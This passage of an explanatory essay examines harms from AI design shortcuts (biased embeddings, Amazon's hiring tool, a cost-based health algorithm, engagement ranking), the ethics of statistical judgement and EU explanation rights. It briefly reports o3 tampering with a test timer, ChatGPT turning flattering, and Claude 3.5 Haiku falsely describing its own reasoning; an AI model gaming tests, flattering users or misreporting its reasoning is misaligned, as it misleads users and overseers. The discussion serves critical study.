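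The cases here support the point about measurement better than the warning about control. O3 interfered with a timer in a programming test, which is far less serious than seizing power. But Christiano's argument applies only to systems that work well in unfamiliar situations and can predict what their graders will notice. If the strong form of the filter critique were true, there would be much less reason to worry about a takeover, but the 2026 proofs have made that reassurance harder to accept.

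## The claim that AI's design shortcuts created an ethical debt

Christiano warns about where training on measurable targets could lead. Nello Cristianini, now at the University of Bath, argues that three design shortcuts, including the use of such targets, have already done harm. He says researchers took these shortcuts when they gave up trying to write down the rules of intelligence.

### How AI became cheap to build

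For decades, researchers tried to discover the principles behind language and vision and program them into computers. As Cristianini (2019) recounts in *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, this approach never produced a viable translation or vision system. From the late 1990s, more and more researchers settled for imitating particular skills, such as reading handwriting or flagging spam, and made three substitutions:

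- *Correlations in place of explicit models.* A translation program no longer needed a theory of grammar. It could use a huge table of phrases and their likely translations.
- *Found data in place of purpose-made data.* Statistical programs need a great many examples, and paying people to produce them is expensive. Researchers turned to text, pictures and records that already existed for other reasons, which they call data "from the wild".
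- *Proxies in place of explicit feedback.* A program also has to learn which of its outputs were good, and few users want to keep telling it. Designers of a search engine in 1996 simply recorded which results people clicked, on the assumption that people click what is relevant.

Cristianini blames these choices for four problems. Text from the web contains its writers' prejudices, so programs that learn from it become biased. A click may reveal a preference or a weakness, and a program that learns from clicks cannot distinguish the two, so it may manipulate people. Companies whose systems learn from behaviour have a reason to collect personal data. And decisions that rest on thousands of faint correlations are hard to explain. In *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (2023), a summary of his book *The Shortcut* (2023), he says good solutions will be hard to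 find because the problems come from the same choices that made the technology possible.

### Borrowing from the future

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992. A team that takes a shortcut to finish its software sooner will have to do extra work later, as a borrower has to repay a loan. For example, storing years as two digits saved memory in the 1970s but left programmers with a lot of code to rewrite before 2000. Taking on the debt can be sensible, but it gathers interest, because changes become harder the longer the shortcut stays in place.

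Cristianini defines ethical debt as technical debt whose future costs come from dealing with ethical problems. These costs include what economists call externalities, which fall on people who had no control over creating them.

The comparison with a loan is imperfect. A software team with technical debt usually does the extra work itself, but the first people to suffer from ethical debt are those the system treats badly. The developer has to rework the system only if a law, a lawsuit or bad publicity forces it to, so it has less reason to avoid the debt.

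Calling something a debt also assumes that the shortcut caused the harm and that undoing it will be expensive. Both assumptions can be tested.

### Prejudice in found text

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Many language programs of the 2010s turned text into such vectors before doing anything else. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, examined an embedding called GloVe that had trained on about 840 billion words from the web. (The journal *Science* published a version of the study in 2017.) They scored each word *w* by comparing it with two sets of words, A and B:

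*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over A − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over B.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If A contains pleasant words and B unpleasant ones, a positive score means that *w* is closer to the pleasant words. To compare two groups, such as flowers and insects, the researchers took the difference between the groups' average scores and divided it by the standard deviation of the scores for all the words in both groups, which gives a result of at most 2.

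In the embedding, flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41), and male names were closer than female names to words about careers rather than family (1.81). The researchers also tested names from an earlier field experiment, in which economists had answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names had been 50% more likely to get an interview. Those names were also closer to pleasant words in the embedding (1.50).

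The size of such effects depends on the choice of words. The career test used eight male and eight female names. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) repeated it on another GloVe embedding, trained on Wikipedia and news reports. The paper found the same pattern with the original names, but only minor differences with a much longer list of baby names.

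They also tried to remove gender from the embedding. If *b* is a vector of length 1 that points from "herself" towards "himself", the corrected vector for a word is

*w*′ = *w* − (*w* · *b*) *b*,

which has no component in that direction. Before the correction, the gender associations of 62 job titles had a correlation of 0.57 with the share of men in those jobs in the UK. Afterwards the correlation was 0.18, which was not statistically significant.

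*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that a similar correction to word embeddings mostly hides the gender bias. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words in another embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that are about gender by definition, and had an algorithm sort the corrected vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. "Nurse" was no longer especially close to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screened job applications could still learn to treat such words alike.

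These results support Cristianini's view that patching one symptom at a time does not work well. They are weaker evidence of harm, since an embedding makes no decisions about anyone.

### The hiring tool that Amazon abandoned

In 2014, a team at Amazon began building programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project based on accounts from five people familiar with it. The programs learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

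Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally, but this removed only the obvious cues and left many others, as correcting the embeddings had. The company could not be sure that the programs would not find other ways to discriminate. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

A mostly male collection of résumés does not by itself explain the bias. Suppose 1,000 men and 100 women applied and the company hired 10% of each. The word "women's" would then carry no information about who was hired, so penalising it would not improve a model's predictions of hiring. So either the women had done worse by whatever measure of success the models used, or the models rewarded résumés for resembling the rest of the collection. Either way, the team had used a questionable proxy for merit, and better data alone might not have helped.

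The case is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The tool often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources said that Amazon closed the project when the results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The sources said that recruiters did look at its recommendations, but nobody has shown that anyone was denied a job because of it.

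### Cost as a proxy for medical need

The best evidence comes from a widely used algorithm that helped hospitals and insurers across the United States choose patients with complex illnesses for programmes of extra help. By industry estimates, algorithms of this kind assess about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using records from a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost the following year.

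The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. The researchers suggest reasons such as poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination.

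To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the top group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm could not match this result so easily, because the simulation used information about how sick patients turned out to be.

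The researchers also trained three new algorithms in the same way, each to predict something different. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each one ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicts | Black patients in the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
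| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The data and training method were the same, so the proxy must have caused the difference. This supports Cristianini's causal claim much more firmly than the embeddings or the hiring tool do.

It also counts against his claim that such problems are hard to fix separately. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same risk scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then helped it change the algorithm's target from cost to a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new version still used correlations and existing records. Choosing the new target took medical knowledge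 and good data, but it did not require rebuilding the technology.

Human oversight had corrected much less. Doctors decided whether to enrol patients whose scores were high but below the automatic threshold, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have raised this share to 26.9%.

### Clicks as a proxy for what people want

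Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicting how users will react. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that this algorithm chose for each of 806 users with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed.

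The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations). Users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets, even though Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted to see, at least in politics.

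Lasting damage from this is harder to show. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For a week, it moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer such posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer than a control group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that come close to zero.

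The experiment changed what people saw but not what X's algorithm maximises, so it is evidence about the effects of seeing hostile posts rather than the effects of maximising clicks. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, but political posts got more than other posts. An algorithm that maximises engagement may therefore show people more political posts, including more hostile ones.

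Other experiments have found no effect. Piccardi and colleagues cite large studies on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, in which switching people to a chronological feed did not measurably change their political attitudes. Milli and colleagues note that many viewers of extreme YouTube videos were later found to arrive through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had once suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. A chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts, which may be why removing the ranking did less than removing the posts. There is good evidence that ranking by engagement promotes anger, but only weak evidence that it has made whole societies more divided.

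### Whether chatbots inherit the debt

Chatbots depend on correlations and found data because they learn statistical patterns from text, much of it from the web. Cristianini points to Italy's privacy authority, which blocked ChatGPT in 2023, objecting among other things that OpenAI had gathered personal data from the web without a legal basis. OpenAI resolved the dispute with disclaimers or new terms and conditions, without changing its training method.

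Evidence that web text makes current chatbots biased is less direct. Prejudice in the training text could partly explain why the small model Llama 3.1 8B changed some of its answers about hospital discharge summaries when only the patient's stated gender changed. But nobody compared the model with one trained on different text, the way Obermeyer and colleagues compared algorithms with different targets.

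Chatbots differ most from older systems in their feedback. Developers ask people which of two answers is better and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. This explicit feedback is close to what Cristianini recommends, but a rating is still a proxy for helpfulness, because people may prefer an answer that flatters them to one that helps. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

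For tasks like programming, developers can replace ratings with automatic tests, but these are proxies too, and o3 gamed one test by tampering with its timer. The problem with proxies therefore remains when developers use measures other than clicks, and it may grow as models get better at finding ways to score well.

Training on ratings may also help with the prejudices in found text. *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy about the embedding study, argues against removing biased associations from a model because they are closely tied to what words mean. It proposes a separate part of the system to control how the model acts on them, as people can learn not to act on their own prejudices. Developers do something similar when they train a chatbot not to give prejudiced answers, although the associations may still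 affect decisions nobody thought to test.

### Whether the shortcuts are to blame

Cristianini grants that the alternatives had failed. Without machine learning, he writes, researchers would still be struggling to write rules for distinguishing cats from dogs. Purpose-made data would have cost a great deal before anyone knew whether it would help, and users often resist giving feedback or do not know what they need. He accepts that taking on the debt may have been the right decision. But if no better system was available, the fair comparison is with what people did before. In the résumé experiment, for example, employers preferred applicants with European American names without using AI.

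Another objection is that some of the biases accurately describe an unjust world. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that the gender associations of 50 job titles correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States. A model built without shortcuts would have to represent the same fact. The health algorithm raises the same difficulty. An explicit causal model of medical spending that included poor access to care as a cause would also have predicted lower costs for Black patients, and the hospital would have selected much the same people. In that case the harm came from choosing cost as the target, and using correlations to predict it made little difference.

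This objection does not account for everything in the embeddings. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared the gender associations of job titles with the actual proportion of women in each job and with people's ratings of how strongly they associate the job with women or men. When the analysis included both, only the ratings had a significant effect. The embedding therefore reflects what people believe about jobs as well as who does them. A model trained on employment records would have learned who does each job without learning those beliefs, so the use of found text is partly to blame.

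Business choices explain other harms better than technical methods do. Counting clicks was a reasonable way to improve a search engine in 1996. The same technique became more worrying when companies used it to recommend things people had not asked for and to sell advertising. Cristianini describes this change himself, and suspects that solutions may have to come from different business models. His examples of lost privacy include Prism, the American surveillance programme that gave intelligence agencies access to emails and live chats. An email company has to store its customers' messages whether or not it trains anything on them, so Prism is hard to blame on machine learning.

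Commercial motives do not fully explain the choice to predict costs either. The company behind the health algorithm had a financial reason to do so, since the programmes exist partly to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues report that non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies build similar algorithms. Cost is a convenient measure because it is easy to find in insurance records, while health is hard to measure, and Cristianini blames this kind of convenience.

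### Paying the debt back

Cristianini suggests requiring explicit models for decisions that people are entitled to have explained, even if those models are less accurate, but he doubts that society will accept the loss. Requiring them would probably also fail to prevent some of the worst problems. A simple, readable version of the health algorithm would have been just as unfair if it predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and records of the patients' later health. Outside researchers can rarely get all of these for a commercial system. Giving them access might do more good than simplifying the model.

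He proposes controlling the "data supply chain" for found data. Developers would record each dataset's source, and regulators could certify which uses each one suits. A collection of web text might be fine for correcting spelling but not for learning the meaning of sensitive words. For important decisions, developers might have to pay for data produced as carefully as clinical trial data. Such records might have prompted Amazon's team to consider sooner what a program would learn from a decade of mostly male résumés.

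Choosing a more respectable source may not be enough to avoid bias. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated their tests on an embedding trained on Google News instead of the open web, and again found large biases. The gender associations of job titles in the two embeddings had a correlation of 0.88. The source does seem to make some difference. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* reports that some biases in separate embeddings trained on tweets from 99 countries were associated with gaps in status and opportunity between men and women. But any large body of ordinary writing will probably contain prejudices, and a certificate can only warn people about them.

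Cristianini also proposes that some systems should learn only from what users deliberately tell them. Milli and colleagues simulated this by ranking the tweets they had collected according to whether users said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility towards political opponents, but it may have favoured tweets that agreed with the user's own views, a fault similar to that of a chatbot that flatters people. Explicit feedback removes the guesswork about what a click means, but people can ask for things that are bad for them or for public debate.

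The experiment on X suggests a less disruptive repair, which is to keep the engagement ranking but move the most hostile posts down. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on the site or how often they shared posts, though a larger study might detect a small one. This method keeps all three shortcuts, and even relies on a language model to recognise hostility. A company would still have to decide which political posts count as hostile, and its decision would apply to millions of users.

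## Whether it is wrong to judge people by statistical cues

The health algorithm was unfair because cost was the wrong target. A correct prediction with a sensible target is a harder case. Suppose a lender refuses a man a loan because people in his postcode often default, and he would have defaulted too. The lender cannot cite anything the man did as a reason for the refusal. If Cristianini is right that AI's builders replace reasons with correlations, many decisions will be like this one, and philosophers disagree about whether such decisions wrong anybody.

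### Treating people as individuals

A common answer is that the lender should have treated the man as an individual. Munch and Knudsen discuss a similar case in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*. Parker, who runs college admissions, glances at an application and discards it because the applicant's name, Muhammad, suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. Most people would say that Parker wrongs Muhammad, but it is hard to say exactly how.

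The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that you treat someone as an individual if and only if you take account of all the relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or not. Parker fails this test because he had Muhammad's CV and hardly used it.

The definition allows statistics because it is hard to see how anyone could do without them. Good grades count in an applicant's favour because earlier applicants with good grades tended to do well. A right that ruled out inferences from other people would rule out judging applicants by their CVs as well as by their names. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes predictions that use only a person's own data from those that use data about similar people, and most machine learning makes the second kind. But even a person's own record of missed payments means little until someone compares it with what other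 borrowers went on to do.

On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, a model that takes a shortcut can fail to treat people as individuals. If applicants' names predicted the outcome well enough in the training data, a hiring model could ignore their work records with almost no increase in its loss. A model that used everything in each applicant's file would treat them as individuals, and might do so more easily than a tired recruiter. This makes the right to be treated as an individual hard to use as an objection to algorithms in general.

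Benjamin Eidelson objects that the definition turns a complaint about a particular kind of disrespect into a general duty to be careful with evidence. A doctor who overlooks a blood test also neglects available information, but the patient would hardly complain of being treated as a mere member of a group. Eidelson thinks Parker's fault is ignoring Muhammad's autonomy, since Muhammad decides whether he commits crimes. Munch and Knudsen reply that locking someone up without good reason also disregards that person's autonomy, though not obviously their individuality. They think Parker should pay attention to Muhammad's agency by looking for evidence of what Muhammad himself believes, wants and intends.

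Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, defines the right in a way that is easier to check. Statistical prediction is allowed, but people must be able to anticipate which facts about them will count and to avoid those facts through their own choices. It is also wrong to rely on facts that merely reflect an unjust distribution of advantages. A borrower can foresee that missed payments will count, but hardly anyone could foresee the effect of thousands of weak correlations. Many machine learning systems would therefore fail this test, however accurate they were. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, draws on Jorgensen's work to argue that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe the right even when they are fair and accurate.

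### Statistics and blame

The objection to bare statistics is strongest where a decision is a finding that someone did something wrong. In Thomson's (1986) *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Mrs Smith swerves at night to avoid a cab weaving across the road and breaks both legs. She cannot see the cab's colour. Only two companies have cabs in town, and Red Cab operated six out of ten of the cabs on the road that night, so the probability that one of its cabs caused the accident is 0.6. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more probable than not, yet most people are reluctant to make Red Cab pay.

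Thomson suggests that the missing ingredient is evidence with a suitable causal connection to what Red Cab is supposed to have done. Any of these would supply it:

- A witness says the cab looked red. If it was red, that would explain why it looked red to the witness.
- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, and it became a drunken brawl. The party would explain why one of its cabs was weaving.
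- A red cab hit a parked car four blocks away soon afterwards, and its driver seemed drunk. The drunkenness would explain both accidents.

Red Cab's share of the traffic explains nothing about this accident, and the accident does not explain the share.

The difference need not lie in the probabilities. Suppose instead that Red Cab operated only 40% of the cabs, and that a witness who is right about colours at night 70% of the time says the cab was red. The probability that it was red is then

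(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61.

This is almost the same as before, but many people would now be readier to hold Red Cab liable.

Thomson explains the reluctance by comparing verdicts with claims to knowledge. If Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, his friend Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose. Alfred still does not *know* it, and should not tell Bert to throw the tickets away. If Bert does lose, Alfred was right only by luck. Suppose that Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man they both hate. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills him. A jury that convicted Tice of murder on those numbers would be in Alfred's position. Thomson sympathises with the view that the jury would be punishing Tice unjustly even if his pellet was the fatal one, which would mean that a correct judgement can wrong someone.

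Thomson also replies to the point that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Our confidence in a witness may well depend on how often such witnesses mistake colours, but we are then confident that there is a causal connection. Statistics can also be evidence of such a connection. If the racial make-up of an employer's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

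Courts do not follow this principle everywhere. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* shows that courts accept statistical evidence as sufficient in some lawsuits over harmful substances. *Statistical evidence and the problem of specification* reports that most scholars have tried to justify the law's refusal to impose liability in cases like Red Cab's, but Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistics can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability.

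Thomson's argument is hard to apply to loans or jobs, because a lender who turns someone down is guessing about the future, not accusing them of anything. The causal distinction is still useful there. Past missed payments and a future default may both result from the borrower's own finances, while a postcode may be linked to default only through the neighbours. This distinction resembles the one between an intended feature and a shortcut, but Bell and Wang found that researchers who call a correlation spurious are often judging its relevance or harm.

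### Accuracy, consequences and human judges

Others think the discomfort is a poor guide and only accuracy and consequences should count. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers a crime committed by 24 of 25 prisoners while the other hid in a shed. A prisoner picked at random is 96% likely to be guilty. Equally reliable eyewitness testimony might trouble a jury less, and Shaviro suggests this may be only because the statistic's 4% risk of error is explicit.

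Over 100 such accidents in Mrs Smith's town, making Red Cab pay every time would be correct about 60 times, and never making it pay would be correct about 40 times. Always making Red Cab pay is therefore the better policy if only mistakes count. But someone who considers all the consequences might hesitate, because Red Cab would pay for every accident involving an unidentified cab, however carefully its drivers drove, and Green Cab would pay for none. Thomson's demand for a causal connection may therefore have practical value even for people who don't share the intuition about luck.

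Defenders of statistical prediction also point out that people judge each other by statistical cues, and do so less carefully. *Differences that make a difference* describes profiling as a universal feature of human thought, whether through intuitive stereotypes or data mining. The employers who preferred résumés with European American names were using a cruder cue than most models do, and nobody could have inspected their reasoning. Replacing an algorithm with human judgement may leave such cues in use and make them harder to detect.

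However, accuracy is often impossible to check in the cases that matter most. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so nobody could find out that the prediction about the man in the opening example was correct. A prediction can also help make itself true, for example if people who cannot borrow never get the chance to build a good record. When many companies buy the same score, its mistakes affect the same people each time. Human prejudice varies more between employers, so an applicant may have better luck elsewhere.

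*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) starts from the fact that even a good rule doesn't work for everyone. We accept this for some rules, such as a landlord's ban on pets, but wrongly refusing someone bail or a loan can make them lose their home or leave their dependants without support. The stakes seem to matter more than whether the evidence is statistical. An accurate guess about which advertisement to show someone probably wrongs nobody, while a murder conviction needs more than a high probability. Loans and jobs fall in between, and Jorgensen's test seems the most useful for them because it depends on whether people had a fair chance to avoid the cue.

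### Guessing sexual orientation from faces

Inference from faces is a hard case for all these positions. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of more than 35,000 photographs from an American dating site. They passed the photographs through an existing face-recognition network and trained a simple classifier on its output. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a heterosexual man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time. For the equivalent pairs of women, it was right 71% of the time. People scored 61% for men and 54% for women. Wang and Kosinski thought the results fitted a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face.

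Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell replied that the classifier could have been using differences in how people present themselves. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and heterosexual people differed, on average, in make-up, glasses and facial hair. They also argued that heterosexual men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below, which makes the jaw look larger. Given two women, one gay and one heterosexual, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was heterosexual, and tossing a coin if both or neither did, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more yes/no questions, such as ones about lipstick and hair length, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the classifier's score.

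This shows only that presentation *could* account for the result for women. John Leuner tested the idea in a 2019 replication with new photographs from dating sites. Changes to a person's make-up, glasses, facial hair or head angle did not alter the models' answers, which counts against the simplest version of the reply. But a model given only heavily blurred faces still scored 63% for men and 72% for women, which means much of the information was in colour and brightness rather than in the fine shape of the face. Leuner left open how much came from anatomy and how much from grooming and lifestyle.

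In "The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions" (2024), Mel Andrews, Andrew Smart and Abeba Birhane treat such studies as a revival of physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face. The charge is fair against the hormone theory, because a classifier's score cannot show why a photograph and a label go together. The predictions still have some worth. The evidence supports the claim that dating photographs contain information about sexual orientation, but it does not establish that the shape of the face reveals it.

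The headline figures also overstate how well such a system would work in an ordinary crowd. Suppose a classifier flagged 80% of gay men and 20% of other men in a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. It would flag 56 gay men and 186 others, so fewer than one in four of those flagged would be gay.

A government that persecuted gay people might use a model that guesses sexual orientation from photographs, whether the model relied on jawlines or glasses. A correct guess could do more harm than a wrong one. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition is little help here, because collecting more information about the person would only make things worse. People who care only about consequences can easily object to the harm, and those who believe in a right to privacy can object that nobody was entitled to know the person's sexual orientation.

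### What European law requires

European law does not forbid decisions based on correlations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, the person consents or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, people can still ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision, according to *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a commentary on a 2023 ruling. That ruling extended Article 22 to credit scores when a lender relies heavily on them.

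It is hard to contest a company's decision without knowing how the company reached it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient, yet the little information the firm gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

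The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied, clear enough for her to understand which of her data it had used and how. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

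The European Union's AI Act adds a right to an explanation in *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 can apply when a human makes the final decision.

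This right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment and employment among the areas affected. The amendment does not mention Article 86, so the article is formally in force, but the right depends on that classification and probably has little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

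### Whether a correlation gives people anything to contest

Suppose the lender tells the man that a different postcode would have got him the loan. He can check whether the lender has his correct address, and he can ask whether postcodes are standing in for ethnicity, which might make the refusal unlawful. He can also argue that he is an exception, if a human will listen. He cannot dispute the correlation itself, because that would take records of thousands of other borrowers. He could respond more fully if the lender cited a missed payment, because he could explain why he missed it.

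BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation under Article 86 should let people recognise possible breaches of the law, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain to a regulator. Such an explanation would have to include much more than the name of the cue the system used.

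The explanation also has to be true. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false description of how it had added two numbers, and a language model that screened loan applications might give an equally plausible but false account of its reasons. The court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" would rule out such an account, but the applicant would be unable to tell that it was false.

Even an accurate explanation can fail to reveal an algorithm's most important fault. A Black patient whom the health algorithm passed over could have learned that the score was low because the predicted costs were low. Revealing the unfairness required comparing thousands of patients, which an individual right to an explanation does not let anyone do.
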